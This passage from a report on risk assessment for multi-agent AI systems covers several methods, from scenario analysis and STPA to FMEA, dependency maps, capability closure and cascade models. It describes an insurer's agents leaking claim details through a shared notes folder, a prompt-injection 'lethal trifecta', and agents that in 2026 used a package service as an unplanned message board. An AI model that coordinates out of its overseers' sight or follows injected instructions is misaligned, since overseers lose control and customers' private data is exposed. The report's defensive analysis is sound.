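| Chaotic markets | Trend-followers, contrarians and manipulators react to each other, so bubbles keep forming and bursting | III |
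| Emergent communication | Grid agents develop signals that operators cannot read and attackers can imitate | IIb, ending in a IIIb collapse |
| Implicit social scoring | Welfare agencies' agents pass on a "high risk" label until it decides how the state treats a person | II, growing into III |

The first four take place in a smart grid, where agents manage home batteries and solar panels, pool the output of many homes, balance the national network and trade across borders. The researchers chose this setting because it combines a fast market with physical equipment, so a failure could cause a blackout as well as a financial loss. The patterns build on each other. Colluding agents can exploit the rising prices that herding produces, and a manipulator can set off herding by faking a trend with a few small purchases.

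The evidence behind the patterns is uneven. Darius and colleagues cite research showing that participants in real energy markets followed each other during oil price swings and the Covid-19 crisis. For collusion, they cite pricing experiments and allegations that US landlords used RealPage's software to keep rents high. For emergent communication, they rely on laboratory work in which agents learned their own signals. One such system reduced communication in smart grids by 30–40% without making the voltage less stable, which gives grid operators a reason to want it. The blackouts used to illustrate the outcome of this pattern, in Italy in 2003 and Ukraine in 2015, show that failures can spread through a grid. Neither involved AI agents inventing a language, so it remains unclear whether such agents would start a failure of this kind.

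### How a label becomes a social score

The six-stage welfare scenario assumes that agencies use AI agents to check applications, pay benefits and investigate fraud, while citizens use their own to apply. No such system exists yet, as far as the researchers know.

The scenario starts when an agency's AI agent labels an applicant for benefits "high risk". The agent may not use the applicant's ethnicity, but postcode and household size can reveal much the same thing, so its score can discriminate without anyone intending it to (proxy discrimination).

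Agents at the employment service and the tax office then receive the label without the data or the model that produced it, and treat it as a fact about the person, like an age or an address.

In the third stage, the agencies' agents reach a consensus. They use similar data and scoring rules, so they tend to reach the same result. Each agent treats the others' agreement as independent confirmation, although their failures are correlated. The few remaining human supervisors have heavy workloads and good reason to trust the agents.

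Next, the consensus starts to influence where money and attention go. Investigators spend more time in the neighbourhoods with the most labels, and partly for that reason they find more violations there. These findings then seem to justify the labels.

By the fifth stage, labelled people face more document requests, longer delays and home inspections, and some stop applying. The system counts the drop in applications as a drop in need, and the agencies cut their budgets. Each side responds reasonably to what it can observe, but their combined responses make the problem worse.

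Finally, trust breaks down. Officials regard the consistent procedure as proof of fairness, but citizens see decisions that nobody can explain, and some withdraw or have their agents do so.

Darius and colleagues draw four general risks from this: early errors that spread, discriminatory allocation of resources, agents adapting in ways that are rational for each of them but strengthen a bad pattern, and distrust that makes agents leave. The first risk applies directly to the insurer. If the intake agent writes in the notes folder that a customer "may be exaggerating", the other two agents can read the remark every time that customer makes a claim.

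Several of the early stages have a precedent in SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. The authorities used it only in poor neighbourhoods, and could pass its risk reports to other agencies without telling the people concerned. However, SyRI was not a group of interacting agents, so it is better evidence that scoring can harm people than that agents will form a consensus by themselves. The evidence for that stage comes from experiments and reviews about how agents develop shared norms. The later stages are even more speculative, and the whole sequence is less likely than any one of its parts, but an assessor can act on the second stage without believing that the sixth will occur.

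### What stories leave out

Scenario analysis covers only what analysts think of. In 2026, OpenAI's agents used a software package service as a message board, a scenario few people would have written. The Fraunhofer researchers had come fairly close in December 2025 when they described emergent communication, but they expected signals that humans couldn't understand, whereas investigators could read the notes that OpenAI's agents left.

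The study gives no probabilities either, and it explicitly does not claim that these systems or harms are inevitable. It describes its coverage of domains as incomplete and leaves prevention to later work. It also notes that Agentology has a syntax but no semantics, meaning that it has rules for drawing a system but none for working out what the drawn system will do. Two assessors could therefore draw the same diagram, predict opposite outcomes from it, and be unable to use the notation to settle the disagreement.

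Scenarios can reasonably omit probabilities, because the identification stage doesn't need them. Any figure would be a guess, since there is no record of failures from a kind of system that hasn't been built. The limits of assessors' imagination are a harder problem, but assessors can at least vary the starting point, for example by writing one scenario for each of the six failure modes that Reid and colleagues list. The Fraunhofer researchers similarly used several starting points. Eight of their 17 general risks come from the two scenarios, and the other nine come from earlier publications and from working through Fromm's types.

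A risk can also be described too generally. One of the 17 risks is that individually safe agents may form an unsafe system. This is true, but the insurer's staff would not know what to check.

### Who controls what

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) depends less on storytelling than scenario analysis does. Nancy Leveson developed it for complex engineered systems, and the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out the procedure. Engineers use it in aviation, rail and car design. It treats accidents as the result of inadequate control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) argues that AI companies should try STPA because their published safety frameworks mention workshops and expert discussions but no systematic way of finding hazards.

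The analyst first lists the losses and then the hazards. A loss is an outcome that the people affected would find unacceptable, and a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. One loss for the insurer is that a stranger learns the details of a customer's claim. The corresponding hazard is that an agent able to write to outsiders holds claim details it doesn't need. The analyst then restates the hazard as a constraint, which is that an agent able to write to outsiders must hold no claim details except those of the customer it is writing to.

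The analyst next draws the control structure, a diagram with commands going down and feedback coming up. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an agent. The insurer's claims manager can switch the agents off and sets their limits, the intake agent directs the records agent, and the records agent's findings lead the payments agent to issue credits. Each controller also has a process model, its picture of what it controls. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, points out that accidents often happen when this picture is wrong.

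In the third step, the analyst considers four ways each control action could be unsafe. The last two actions below exist only after the email tool is added.

| Control action | Withheld | Given when it is unsafe | Mistimed or out of order | Stopped too soon or continued too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments agent issues a credit | A customer who is owed money gets nothing | One complaint earns two £50 credits | The money leaves before the records agent corrects a mistake | Not applicable to a single payment |
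| Intake agent sends an email | Nobody asks for a missing claim number | The email contains another customer's claim details | The question arrives after the wrong person has been paid | The agent keeps chasing a customer who has replied |
| Manager switches off the email tool | A leak continues | Customers with urgent cases get no reply | Hundreds of emails have already gone | The tool comes back before anyone has found the cause |

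The double credit was possible from the first day. In the staff's test, the payments agent refused every credit above £50. It would still pass that test, because both payments are within the limit. No agent has broken a rule, but there is no limit on credit per complaint.

The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe action could happen. These explanations, known in STPA as loss scenarios, are much narrower than the Fraunhofer stories. For example, the intake agent might search the notes folder for a missing claim number, find claim details next to it, and quote them to be helpful. The manager doesn't intervene because its process model still shows the intake agent as having no access to claim files.

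The insurer added the email tool before the notes folder, so at first the intake agent had no claim files to leak. An analyst using STPA at that point would still have asked what an unsafe email might contain and written down the constraint. Adding the folder would have left the constraint valid but removed the reason for thinking the system satisfied it.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) analyses a hypothetical agent that can list calendar events, change them and send email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. All three tools work correctly, but the agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in an email to colleagues.

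The researchers adapted STPA by asking what each affected person values, treating the opposite of each value as a loss, and deriving requirements from those losses. They then turned the requirements into rules that software can enforce, such as a rule that an email must not include information its recipient shouldn't see. To test the rules, they built a formal model of the agent and searched every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The search quickly found leaks without the rules but found none when they were enforced. The agent could still move meetings and notify people under the rules.

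This result is stronger than a list of hazards, but it holds for a model of one agent with three tools, and the software to enforce the rules on real agents was planned but not yet built. The rules also need reliable labels. At the insurer, somebody would have to mark the notes in the folder that contain private details, and any they missed could still leak.

### Going part by part

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an older and more familiar method, engineers list how each part of a system can fail, why, what would happen, how they would notice and what would limit the damage. In a row for the insurer's records agent, they might write that it opens the wrong file because two customers have the same name, that the wrong person then gets a credit, and that checking the policy number would prevent this.

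FMEA works well for faults of this kind. When the email tool is introduced, the analyst adds rows for a mistyped address and a message that never goes out. But an analyst who looks only for malfunctions won't find the later leak, because every part works as designed when the folder stores a note, the intake agent reads it and the tool delivers the email. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) set FMEA aside for this reason when they studied a coding agent inside an AI company in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They also rejected fault trees and event trees, which trace harm through failures of individual parts and assume a clear triggering event.

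*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends FMEA to cover tools, people and organisations as well as models, and adds communication failures and emergent collective behaviour for multi-agent systems. A row for communication between the intake and records agents would be a more useful prompt than one for "emergent behaviour", which names the result but not where the analyst should look. Mylius doesn't claim that STPA is the only method that could find the causes he identified.

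| Method | What it finds before the email tool | What it finds afterwards | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario analysis | Customers who learn which complaints earn a credit | Assistants that use the agent's replies to improve false complaints | The leak, if nobody imagines it |
| STPA | Two credits for one complaint | Private details in an email, or a switch-off that comes too late | Outsiders who change their tactics |
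| FMEA | A wrong file or a misread request | A mistyped address or an unsent message | Harm from parts that all work as designed |

The insurer has good reason to use all three methods. Only scenario analysis naturally includes the customers' assistants, because an STPA analyst who draws the system boundary around the firm will treat them as part of the environment.

### Several agents at once

The published STPA studies of AI mostly concern one agent and the people around it. Carlucci and colleagues, for example, model three controllers: an oversight team, a software engineer and the coding agent. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) applies STPA's four kinds of unsafe action to a threat model with several agents. It argues that analysts have to examine agents acting together (coalitions), information that outlasts a task (persistent state) and agents handing work to each other as they go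 (dynamic delegation). The insurer's leak involves coalitions and persistent state.

Examining combinations quickly becomes laborious. If each of the insurer's three agents had two control actions, the analyst would have six actions and 24 questions. There are 12 ways to pair actions by different agents, and with four kinds of unsafe action on each side, that makes 192 more questions. *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, Kopeikin's doctoral thesis, supervised by Leveson, presents a version of STPA for teams that share control. It groups similar combinations so the analyst doesn't have to examine each one. When applied to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, it found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. Language-model agents have far less clearly defined roles than aircraft teams, so the insurer's combinations may be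 harder to group.

### When the control structure moves

The main objection to using STPA on agents is that the method needs a stable control structure. If the insurer's records agent starts five helpers, the control diagram will be missing five controllers. The agent that came to coordinate others at OpenAI would have been missing too. Even without such changes, *RL-STPA* (2026) notes that STPA's steps fit engineered components more clearly than behaviour learned through training.

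Defenders reply that STPA was meant for systems that change. Leveson's 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World* includes a step for considering how controls degrade over time. Mylius adds that a control diagram makes updates easier, because analysts can trace which actions a change affects. At the insurer, analysts could add the email tool to the diagram and keep most of their analysis of credits.

A change of model is harder to see because it may not alter any box or arrow in the diagram. Carlucci and colleagues therefore combined STPA with the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which is used to study how ordinary variations in daily work can add up to a dangerous state. They had already used STPA to identify the hazard that safeguards no longer match the model's abilities. With FRAM, they described how this could happen without an obvious mistake. A new model could arrive overnight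 while the monitoring is still set for the old one, or staff could gradually add exceptions and remove alerts that never seem to catch anything. They worked from public documents and have not confirmed that either happens in practice. FRAM also assumes that nobody is deliberately trying to get around the controls, which would have been a poor assumption at OpenAI in July 2026.

Cost is another objection. Mylius answers it with a pilot at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects and concluded that doing the analysis earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is encouraging, but one of the handbook's authors co-wrote the report on the pilot, and the estimate depends on a judgement about what would otherwise have happened. Mylius also suggests having language models do part of the work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies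 STPA to such a tool and identifies new hazards, such as a tampered system description that steers the analysis. An insurer that used its agents' own model to check them would risk missing the same problems the agents miss.

Like scenarios, STPA doesn't show how likely a hazard is. Carlucci and colleagues left their hazards unranked because they had no operational data, and they expect other analysts to draw different control structures from the same sources. STPA records those choices so that others can challenge them. Mylius considers expert judgement the best available option where data are scarce and the possible harm is severe. Expert judgement is a reasonable basis for deciding what to investigate, but the insurer would still need measurements before deciding how much to spend on each hazard.

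The replies about change are convincing for changes that somebody has noticed, but they don't help much when a connection is missing from the diagram. No commands pass to or from the notes folder, so an analyst drawing who controls what could easily leave it out, as they could OpenAI's package service. Agentology has a line for this kind of contact, but assessors can only draw it if they know the folder is there. They first need a record of what every agent can read and write, including services that nobody thinks of as a means of control.

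## Mapping dependencies between agents, tools and shared services

A dependency map lists agents, tools, data and shared services, and shows which of them rely on or can affect others. It includes things that give no commands, such as the insurer's notes folder. Assessors who also know how capabilities combine can use the map to calculate what the agents could bring about together.

### What the map records

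Software companies already keep bills of materials, which list the components of a program. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, extend the idea to agents by adding what each agent has permission to do. Their format has fields for the agent's owner, model, tools, permissions, data sources, memory, approval steps and logs, and for its power to delegate work. Assessors can mark a field as unknown, which keeps the gap visible. The insurer's map would need at least these entries:

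| Entry | At the insurer | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Intake, records and payments agents | Design documents |
| Models | The language model that all three use, with its version | Supplier's notices |
| Tools | Email, file search, credits | Software settings |
| Permissions | The payments agent may issue up to £50 | Access settings |
| Data | Customers' emails, private claim files | Design documents, access settings |
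| Shared services | The notes folder | Access settings, logs |
| Suppliers | The company that provides the model | Contracts |
| People | The manager who can switch the agents off | Staff procedures |

The entry for the model is hard to verify when a closed model runs on a supplier's computers, because the firm cannot fingerprint the model's files as it could if it ran the model itself. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) therefore relies instead on a certificate in which the supplier vouches for the version. Packaged skills, which add abilities to an agent, raise a similar problem because one skill may rely on others. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes recording the version, fingerprint, permissions and known weaknesses of every skill in the chain.

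The map also needs links between its entries. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that reads the source code of an agent system and draws these links automatically. Some links join an agent to its model, instructions, tools and memory. Others run from an agent, through any approval step, to the tools it can call and the agents it can hand work to. A third set shows where information can travel, so if one agent writes to a shared memory and another reads it, the program draws a path from the first to the second through the memory. The insurer's notes folder would create such paths in both directions between every pair of agents.

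A long inventory is of little help without links between its items. The researchers ran AgentFlow and several inventory tools on 100 projects. One inventory tool listed 3,615 items and no links, while AgentFlow found 2,295 items and 1,008 links. The insurer might learn from the longer list that it has a language model and some software packages, but not which agent can send email.

### Design documents, permissions and logs

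Design documents describe the connections that staff intended, permissions determine which ones are possible, and logs record the ones that agents have used. The insurer's staff would start with the two connections in the original design. They would then add the other four, because the folder's permissions let every agent read and write. Finally, they would check the logs for connections that agents have used, such as the intake agent opening notes written by the records agent.

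Differences between the sources are useful. A connection that appears in the logs but not in the design is unplanned, and an agent may not need a permission that the logs never show it using.

Source code is a good starting point for mapping dependencies, but it doesn't contain all of them. Wang, Hou and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 Python projects from GitHub to find paths by which text in a prompt could influence a powerful tool, such as one that sends messages or runs commands. It flagged 238 projects. Two of the researchers checked 100 of its reports by hand and judged 73 correct. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, the path existed but the tool at the end was less dangerous than AgentFlow had rated it, often because it could only read data.

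The researchers also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but no warning, and found nine missed risks. Most involved custom connections or tools that the program attached while running. A map made only from code is therefore least reliable for agents that gain tools as they work.

### Pairs and groups

Testing every combination of agents soon becomes impractical as more agents are added. Among *n* agents there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Each agent can be in or out of a group, so there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible groups of one or more agents.

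| Agents | Pairs | Possible groups |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,575 |

If each test took a minute, testing every pair among 20 agents would take just over three hours, and testing every group would take about two years. Some harms occur only when more than two components interact, so testing only pairs can miss them.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an agent becomes dangerous when it has access to private data, reads text that an attacker could have written, and can send information out. An attacker might hide an instruction in an email, and the agent might follow it and send out the private data. This kind of attack fails if any of the three capabilities is missing.

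A map of ordinary arrows can't represent a leak that requires three capabilities together, because an arrow from one capability to another means that the first is enough to get the second. An arrow from "send email" to "leak" would make every system with an email tool appear able to leak private files, but omitting all such arrows would make the leak appear impossible. The assessor needs a single link that starts from all three capabilities.

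The capabilities may also belong to different agents. After the insurer adds the email tool, the intake agent has two of the three capabilities and the records agent has the third, so testing the two agents together could reveal the leak once the notes folder connects them. If a separate agent handled outgoing email, no pair of agents would have all three capabilities.

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. They found that 1,062 of the tools (8.7%) and 370 of the servers (27.2%) could contribute to such a leak. A supplier that checks only its own server can't know which other tools its customers will combine with it.

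### Capability closure

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a way to calculate which capabilities a system can reach from a given set. The assessor lists the capabilities and writes rules of the form (*S*, *T*), meaning that a system with every capability in *S* also gets every capability in *T*. Mathematicians call such a rule a hyperedge because it can join more than two points, unlike an ordinary edge. The rule doesn't apply if the system lacks any capability in *S*.

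The closure of a starting set *A*, written cl(*A*), is the smallest set that contains *A* and obeys every rule. In other words, it is everything the system can reach by combining what it has. An assessor finds it in three steps:

1. Start with the capabilities in *A*.
2. Find every rule whose ingredients are all in the set, and add its results.
3. Repeat the second step until a round adds nothing new.

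The result is a fixed point: applying the rules again leaves it unchanged. The procedure always stops, because every round except the last adds at least one capability and the list of capabilities is finite. The assessor also lists the forbidden outcomes, *F*, and *A* is safe if cl(*A*) contains none of them.

Spera's algorithm saves work by counting, for each rule, the required capabilities that the system still lacks. Whenever the system gains a capability, the algorithm lowers the count of each rule that needs it, and a rule applies when its count reaches zero. With *n* capabilities, *m* rules and at most *k* required capabilities per rule, the work grows in proportion to *n* + *mk*. For 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules that each require up to four, that is roughly 21,000 basic steps, which a computer can do almost instantly.

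The main theorem is that two safe sets of capabilities can be unsafe together. The proof uses three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*. Only *f* is forbidden, and the only rule is that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together give *f*. An agent with only *u*₁ can't use the rule, so its closure is {*u*₁}, which is safe. Likewise, the closure of an agent with only *u*₂ is {*u*₂}, which is also safe. But the closure of both capabilities together is {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}, which is unsafe.

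If each arrow on the map runs from one capability to one other, two agents together can't reach anything that neither could reach alone. Anything they reach lies at the end of a chain of arrows from a capability that one of them already has, so that agent could have reached it alone.

Safe sets can become unsafe when combined, which Spera acknowledges "is not a new mathematical observation". Logicians described the underlying calculation in 1976, and security researchers have long studied how people combine harmless permissions to do harm. The application to AI agents is new.

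Spera also has a commercial interest. The paper declares a provisional patent on its methods, and *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (Spera, 2026) projects that a large telecoms company could gain $20.7 million a year from them. The patent is no reason to doubt the proof, which anyone can check in a minute, but the broader claims need more scrutiny.

### The insurer's closure, worked by hand

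Suppose the insurer's staff use a letter for each capability:

| Letter | Capability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| O | Read text from outsiders | Intake agent |
| P | Read private claim files | Records agent |
| C | Issue a credit | Payments agent |
| E | Send email outside the firm | Intake agent, after the change |
| M | Match a complaint to a claim file | A combination |
| S | Compensate the right customer | A combination |
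| L | Leak claim files (forbidden) | A combination |

The analysis uses three rules: O and P together give M, M and C together give S, and O, P and E together give L. It then calculates the closure with and without the email tool.

| Round | Before the email tool | After the email tool |
|---|---|---|
| Start | O, P, C | O, P, C, E |
| 1 | Adds M | Adds M and L |
| 2 | Adds S | Adds S |
| 3 | Adds nothing | Adds nothing |
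| Closure | O, P, C, M, S | O, P, C, E, M, S, L |

The change makes a safe system unsafe. The first calculation already shows that only one condition for the leak is missing, so staff who ran it on the first day would have known that any tool for sending messages out needed a new assessment.

These rules treat all capabilities as shared among the agents, but the intake agent couldn't see claim details until the insurer added the notes folder, so the alarm comes too early. The staff could make the rules more precise by adding N for the folder and D for claim details that the intake agent can read. P and N would then give D, and O, D and E would give L. Under these rules, the closure contains the leak only once the system has both the email tool and the folder.

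The more precise rules raise fewer false alarms, but their result depends on somebody having recorded the folder. If nobody did, they would show the system as safe when the leak was already possible, while the cruder rules would catch it. For a rare but ruinous harm such as the loss of the claim files, the cruder rules are the better default, and the staff can use the precise ones to decide how urgent an alarm is.

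### Minimal unsafe sets

A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one member is removed. Under the insurer's original rules, {O, P, E} is the only one apart from the leak itself. Once assessors have a complete list of these sets, they can check a new group of agents by pooling its capabilities and seeing whether the pool contains any set on the list.

Closure can also reduce the number of groups that need testing. Every subset of a safe set is safe, so if the pooled capabilities of 20 agents can't reach anything forbidden, one calculation shows that all 1,048,575 possible groups are safe under the model's rules. Assessors need to test smaller groups only if the pooled set is unsafe and they want to know which combinations are responsible.

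An assessor can easily find one minimal unsafe set by removing capabilities one at a time and putting one back only if the remaining set has become safe. Checking a proposed set of *b* capabilities takes at most *b* + 1 closure computations, one for the whole set and one with each member removed. Because this check is fast, Spera's claim that it is coNP-complete can't be right unless every problem in coNP, including those with no known fast solution, also has one.

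Finding all the minimal unsafe sets, or the smallest one, is much harder. If a harm needs 20 ingredients and either of two tools can supply each, 2²⁰ (1,048,576) minimal combinations of tools can produce it. No known method finds the smallest unsafe set quickly in every case. This isn't a problem for the insurer's handful of rules, but a company with thousands of tools may have to settle for a partial list.

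Even small examples are easy to get wrong by hand. In Spera's telecoms example, three customer-service agents can each classify requests and look up customers. Under the rules, classification gives access to billing history, and classification plus lookup gives access to payment history. The two histories together allow a bulk export of customers' accounts, which is forbidden. Each agent alone can therefore reach the export, but Spera calls all three safe and lists two minimal unsafe sets, although the rules produce five.

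Two claims in the main paper also fail on its own three-capability example. Adding *u*₁ to an empty set gains one capability, while adding it to a set containing only *u*₂ gains two. This contradicts the claim of diminishing returns, that a capability never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. A system with no capabilities could also safely gain *u*₁, but *u*₁ is missing from the paper's list of near misses, which is supposed to include every safe first addition. The list draws only on rules that lack one ingredient, and the example's only rule lacks two. Assessors therefore shouldn't treat the method's output as a complete list of safe additions. Neither error affects the closure calculation or the main theorem.

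### Updating the result

Assessors don't have to start again after every change. If an agent gains a capability, the assessors add it to the old closure and continue the rounds. At the insurer, adding E to {O, P, C, M, S} produces L in the next round. If the assessors add a rule, they check whether the closure contains all the rule's ingredients. If it does, they add the results and continue. Otherwise, the closure stays the same.

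A rule that doesn't apply yet still needs to be kept, because a later tool might supply what it lacks. Such a rule can also create a new minimal unsafe set. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) translates the rules into a database language whose existing methods can limit some recalculation to the parts a change affects. Keeping the list of minimal unsafe sets up to date remains an open problem.

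In the model, deleting a capability or a rule can only shrink the closure, so a safe system stays safe. Assessors need to recalculate only to find out what it can still do. Removing an agent from a real system is less simple. Suppose the insurer had a fourth agent that blocked outgoing emails containing claim details. Removing it would take away a capability but make a leak easier. Spera's rules can require something to be present but not absent, so the assessor would have to enter "send unchecked email" as a capability the system gains when the checker is removed. Removing the records agent would also leave its old notes in the folder.

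### The test on 900 trajectories

To estimate how common AND-rules are, Spera examined 900 trajectories (sequences of tool calls for completing a task) from two public collections published in 2023. In 383 of them (42.6%, 95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%), at least one step depended on several earlier capabilities together.

| Collection | Trajectories | Share with an AND-dependency |
|---|---|---|
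| ToolBench G3 | 500 | 47.4% |
| TaskBench DAG | 400 | 36.5% |
| Both | 900 | 42.6% |

TaskBench came with labels for the dependencies. For ToolBench, a program inferred them, and two people labelled a sample of 50 trajectories. Their agreement was 0.81, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This supports the labels but doesn't show how many dependencies the program missed or wrongly inferred.

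Most dependencies of this kind are probably ordinary, such as needing both a price and a date to book a flight, so the 42.6% is not the share of unsafe systems. Spera doesn't claim that any of the 383 caused an incident. The confidence interval accounts for chance variation in the sample, but not for labelling errors or differences between these tasks and the work that companies give agents in 2026. The two collections have clearly different rates, so the combined figure depends on how many trajectories came from each.

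The reporting is also inconsistent. One passage describes a study of four collections, but results for two of them were still pending. Spera's Datalog paper describes the same 900 cases as sessions in a telecoms deployment. The figures are good enough to show that a map of single arrows would misrepresent many multi-tool tasks, but an assessor shouldn't use 42.6% as an estimate for any particular system.

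### Limits of the calculation

A closure can contain only what the rules allow, so the analysis can miss a harm if a rule is missing. Willison's combination covers an attacker who plants an instruction, but the intake agent could also leak claim details by accident. To cover this, the staff would add a rule that P and E give L. {P, E} would then be a minimal unsafe set, and {O, P, E} would no longer be minimal because it would be unsafe even without O.

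Hazard analysis, scenarios and past incidents are good sources of rules. Staff need to review the rules when the model changes, because a stronger model may manage combinations that the old one couldn't.

The closure shows what is possible, but estimating how likely it is takes trials or operating records. An assessor who knew only the capabilities of OpenAI's agents could have predicted that contact through the shared package service was possible, but not which agents would attempt it.

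The model also does not represent repetition. The payments agent can issue a £50 credit, and issuing a second credit for the same complaint uses the same capability. The double payment identified through STPA would therefore leave the closure unchanged unless someone entered it as a separate outcome with its own rule.

### Finding connections missing from the map

Logs can reveal some unplanned connections. Assessors look for any place where one agent writes something and another later reads it. The search should include calendars, software package services and anything else that agents share, even if it isn't meant for communication. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) uses live monitoring in a similar way to find software components that load only after a program starts.

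But logs cover only past activity, and only in services that keep them. Assessors have to probe for connections that agents haven't used yet, such as OpenAI's package service before agents first used it.

A simple program can do the first part of this by logging in with each agent's account, leaving a harmless marker wherever the account can write, and checking which other accounts can read it. The insurer's folder has six directions to test. The result doesn't depend on the language model's behaviour, so a model update alone doesn't invalidate it, although a change of permissions does.

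The staff can then test whether the agents pass information along these connections. They add an invented customer with a unique claim number to a test copy of the claim files, send the agents ordinary requests, and search for that number in the notes, the agents' inputs and the outgoing emails, which all go to a test address. Finding the number in a message meant for someone else confirms a leak. The connection may still be open even if the number doesn't appear. In one 2026 experiment, agents left a message board unused when their configuration didn't mention it.

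Wang and colleagues suggest using AgentFlow's map to choose the riskiest paths and then testing whether an attacker could exploit them. This saves effort and removes false alarms, but it leaves out any path that isn't on the map. The insurer's staff should therefore use some of their tests to look for connections the map doesn't show. For example, they could check the intake agent's inputs for the invented claim number even if the map shows no connection from the records agent.

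## Estimating how far a failure spreads

A dependency map shows which agents a failure could reach, but an assessor also needs to know how many it is likely to reach. Cascades and correlated failures need separate estimates, because cutting connections can stop a cascade but won't fix a flaw in a shared model.

The simplest estimate counts every agent downstream of the failure, meaning every agent that depends on the failed one directly or through others. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a control system for financial firms that blocks all of these agents when one fails its checks. In a simulation of 17 agents, one agent failed, the system blocked six others, and ten kept running. This is a sensible way to contain a failure if blocking too many agents does less harm than blocking too few. As a forecast, the count is too high, because agents don't accept every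 error they receive. It is also useless when connections form a circle. The insurer's notes folder puts each agent downstream of the other two, so the count is three whichever one fails.

### How many failures one error causes

Suppose each agent passes its work to *k* others, and each of those accepts an error in it with probability *q*. One failure then causes *m* = *kq* further failures on average. Each of those causes *m* more, which makes *m*² in the second round, *m*³ in the third, and so on. The expected total, including the original failure, is

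1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1/(1 − *m*)

as long as *m* is below 1. With *q* = 0.2, the results are:

| Links per agent (*k*) | Further failures per failure (*m*) | Expected total | Chance that the error stops at the first agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.67 | 64% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 51% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 5 | 41% |
| 5 | 1.0 | No limit | 33% |

Going from three links to four doubles the expected total, and a fifth link reaches the threshold, where it has no limit. Near the threshold, small mistakes in measuring *q* greatly change the estimate. Suppose a firm's agents have four links each and accept 20 of 100 errors that staff planted. The 95% confidence interval for *q* runs from about 0.13 to 0.29, so the expected total could be as low as about two failures or have no limit.

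Even above the threshold, most errors may die out by themselves. With six links per agent, *m* is 1.2, but about 63% of errors still die out, while the rest spread until they run out of agents to affect. If staff planted five errors in such a system, there would be a one-in-ten chance that all five died out, and the staff might wrongly conclude that large cascades can't happen.

The formula assumes that all agents have the same number of links and the same *q*, that they decide independently, and that the error can always reach new agents. The insurer's original design is close enough to these assumptions. An error by the intake agent could reach the records agent and then the payments agent, where the chain ends, so the expected total is 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 = 1.24. The formula gives 1.25 with one link per agent.

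Loops make the formula less reliable. With the notes folder, each of the insurer's agents has two links, and the formula gives 1.67, which is too high because it counts some agents twice. The correct figure is 1.46 if each agent gets one chance to accept the error from each of the others. But a shared folder may give agents many chances. If an agent has a 20% chance of accepting a false note each time it reads it, it has an 89% chance of accepting the note at least once in ten readings. The real figure is probably lower, since an agent that has rejected a note once is likely to reject it again.

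A check that catches a fraction *c* of errors before they spread lowers *m* to *kq*(1 − *c*). In the system with five links, a check that catches half the errors brings the expected total down to two. A mediocre check can therefore prevent large cascades, provided it doesn't miss the same errors as the agents it checks.

### Loops, recovery and measured rates

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model loops and recovery directly. They follow the probability that each agent holds a particular false claim from one round to the next. In every round, an agent that holds the claim drops it with probability δ. An agent that doesn't hold it can adopt it, with probability β, from each agent whose output it reads and which does hold it. A small error grows at first if

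β × spectral radius > δ

The spectral radius, which is calculated from the map, measures how strongly the connections feed back into themselves. It is *n* − 1 if all *n* agents read each other and 0 if there are no loops. The insurer's was 0 before the notes folder and 2 afterwards. If β were 0.2, an error would now grow unless agents dropped it at a rate of at least 40% per round.

This test can't show how far an error spreads in a system without loops, such as the insurer's original chain. The chain's spectral radius is 0, so the test never predicts growth, even if every agent accepts every error and a mistake by the intake agent always reaches the payments agent. Assessors should use the test for systems with loops and multiply along the chain for those without.

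Xie and colleagues fitted their model to experiments in which they planted a false claim in groups of agents with different layouts. In the main version of the model, β was between 0.37 and 0.92, and δ was never above 0.025, so agents hardly ever dropped the claim once they had accepted it. By the end, the average share of agents holding it was between 82% and 100%. The decentralised layout had the lowest β, but the claim still reached 98% of its agents. A low acceptance rate per link therefore gives little protection if there are many links. The model fits the data closely, but this is only weak evidence that errors spread in exactly this way, because a model with two adjustable numbers can fit many curves that rise and level off.

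An agent can also partly correct an error or make it worse, but a model of acceptance and rejection leaves this out. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure these effects in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. They run the same task with and without a planted error, and another language model scores how much each agent's input and output changed. They use these scores to estimate how each agent transforms four kinds of error, such as factual mistakes and irrelevant material. They then multiply the estimates in the order the agents work, treating each round of a loop as a separate step.

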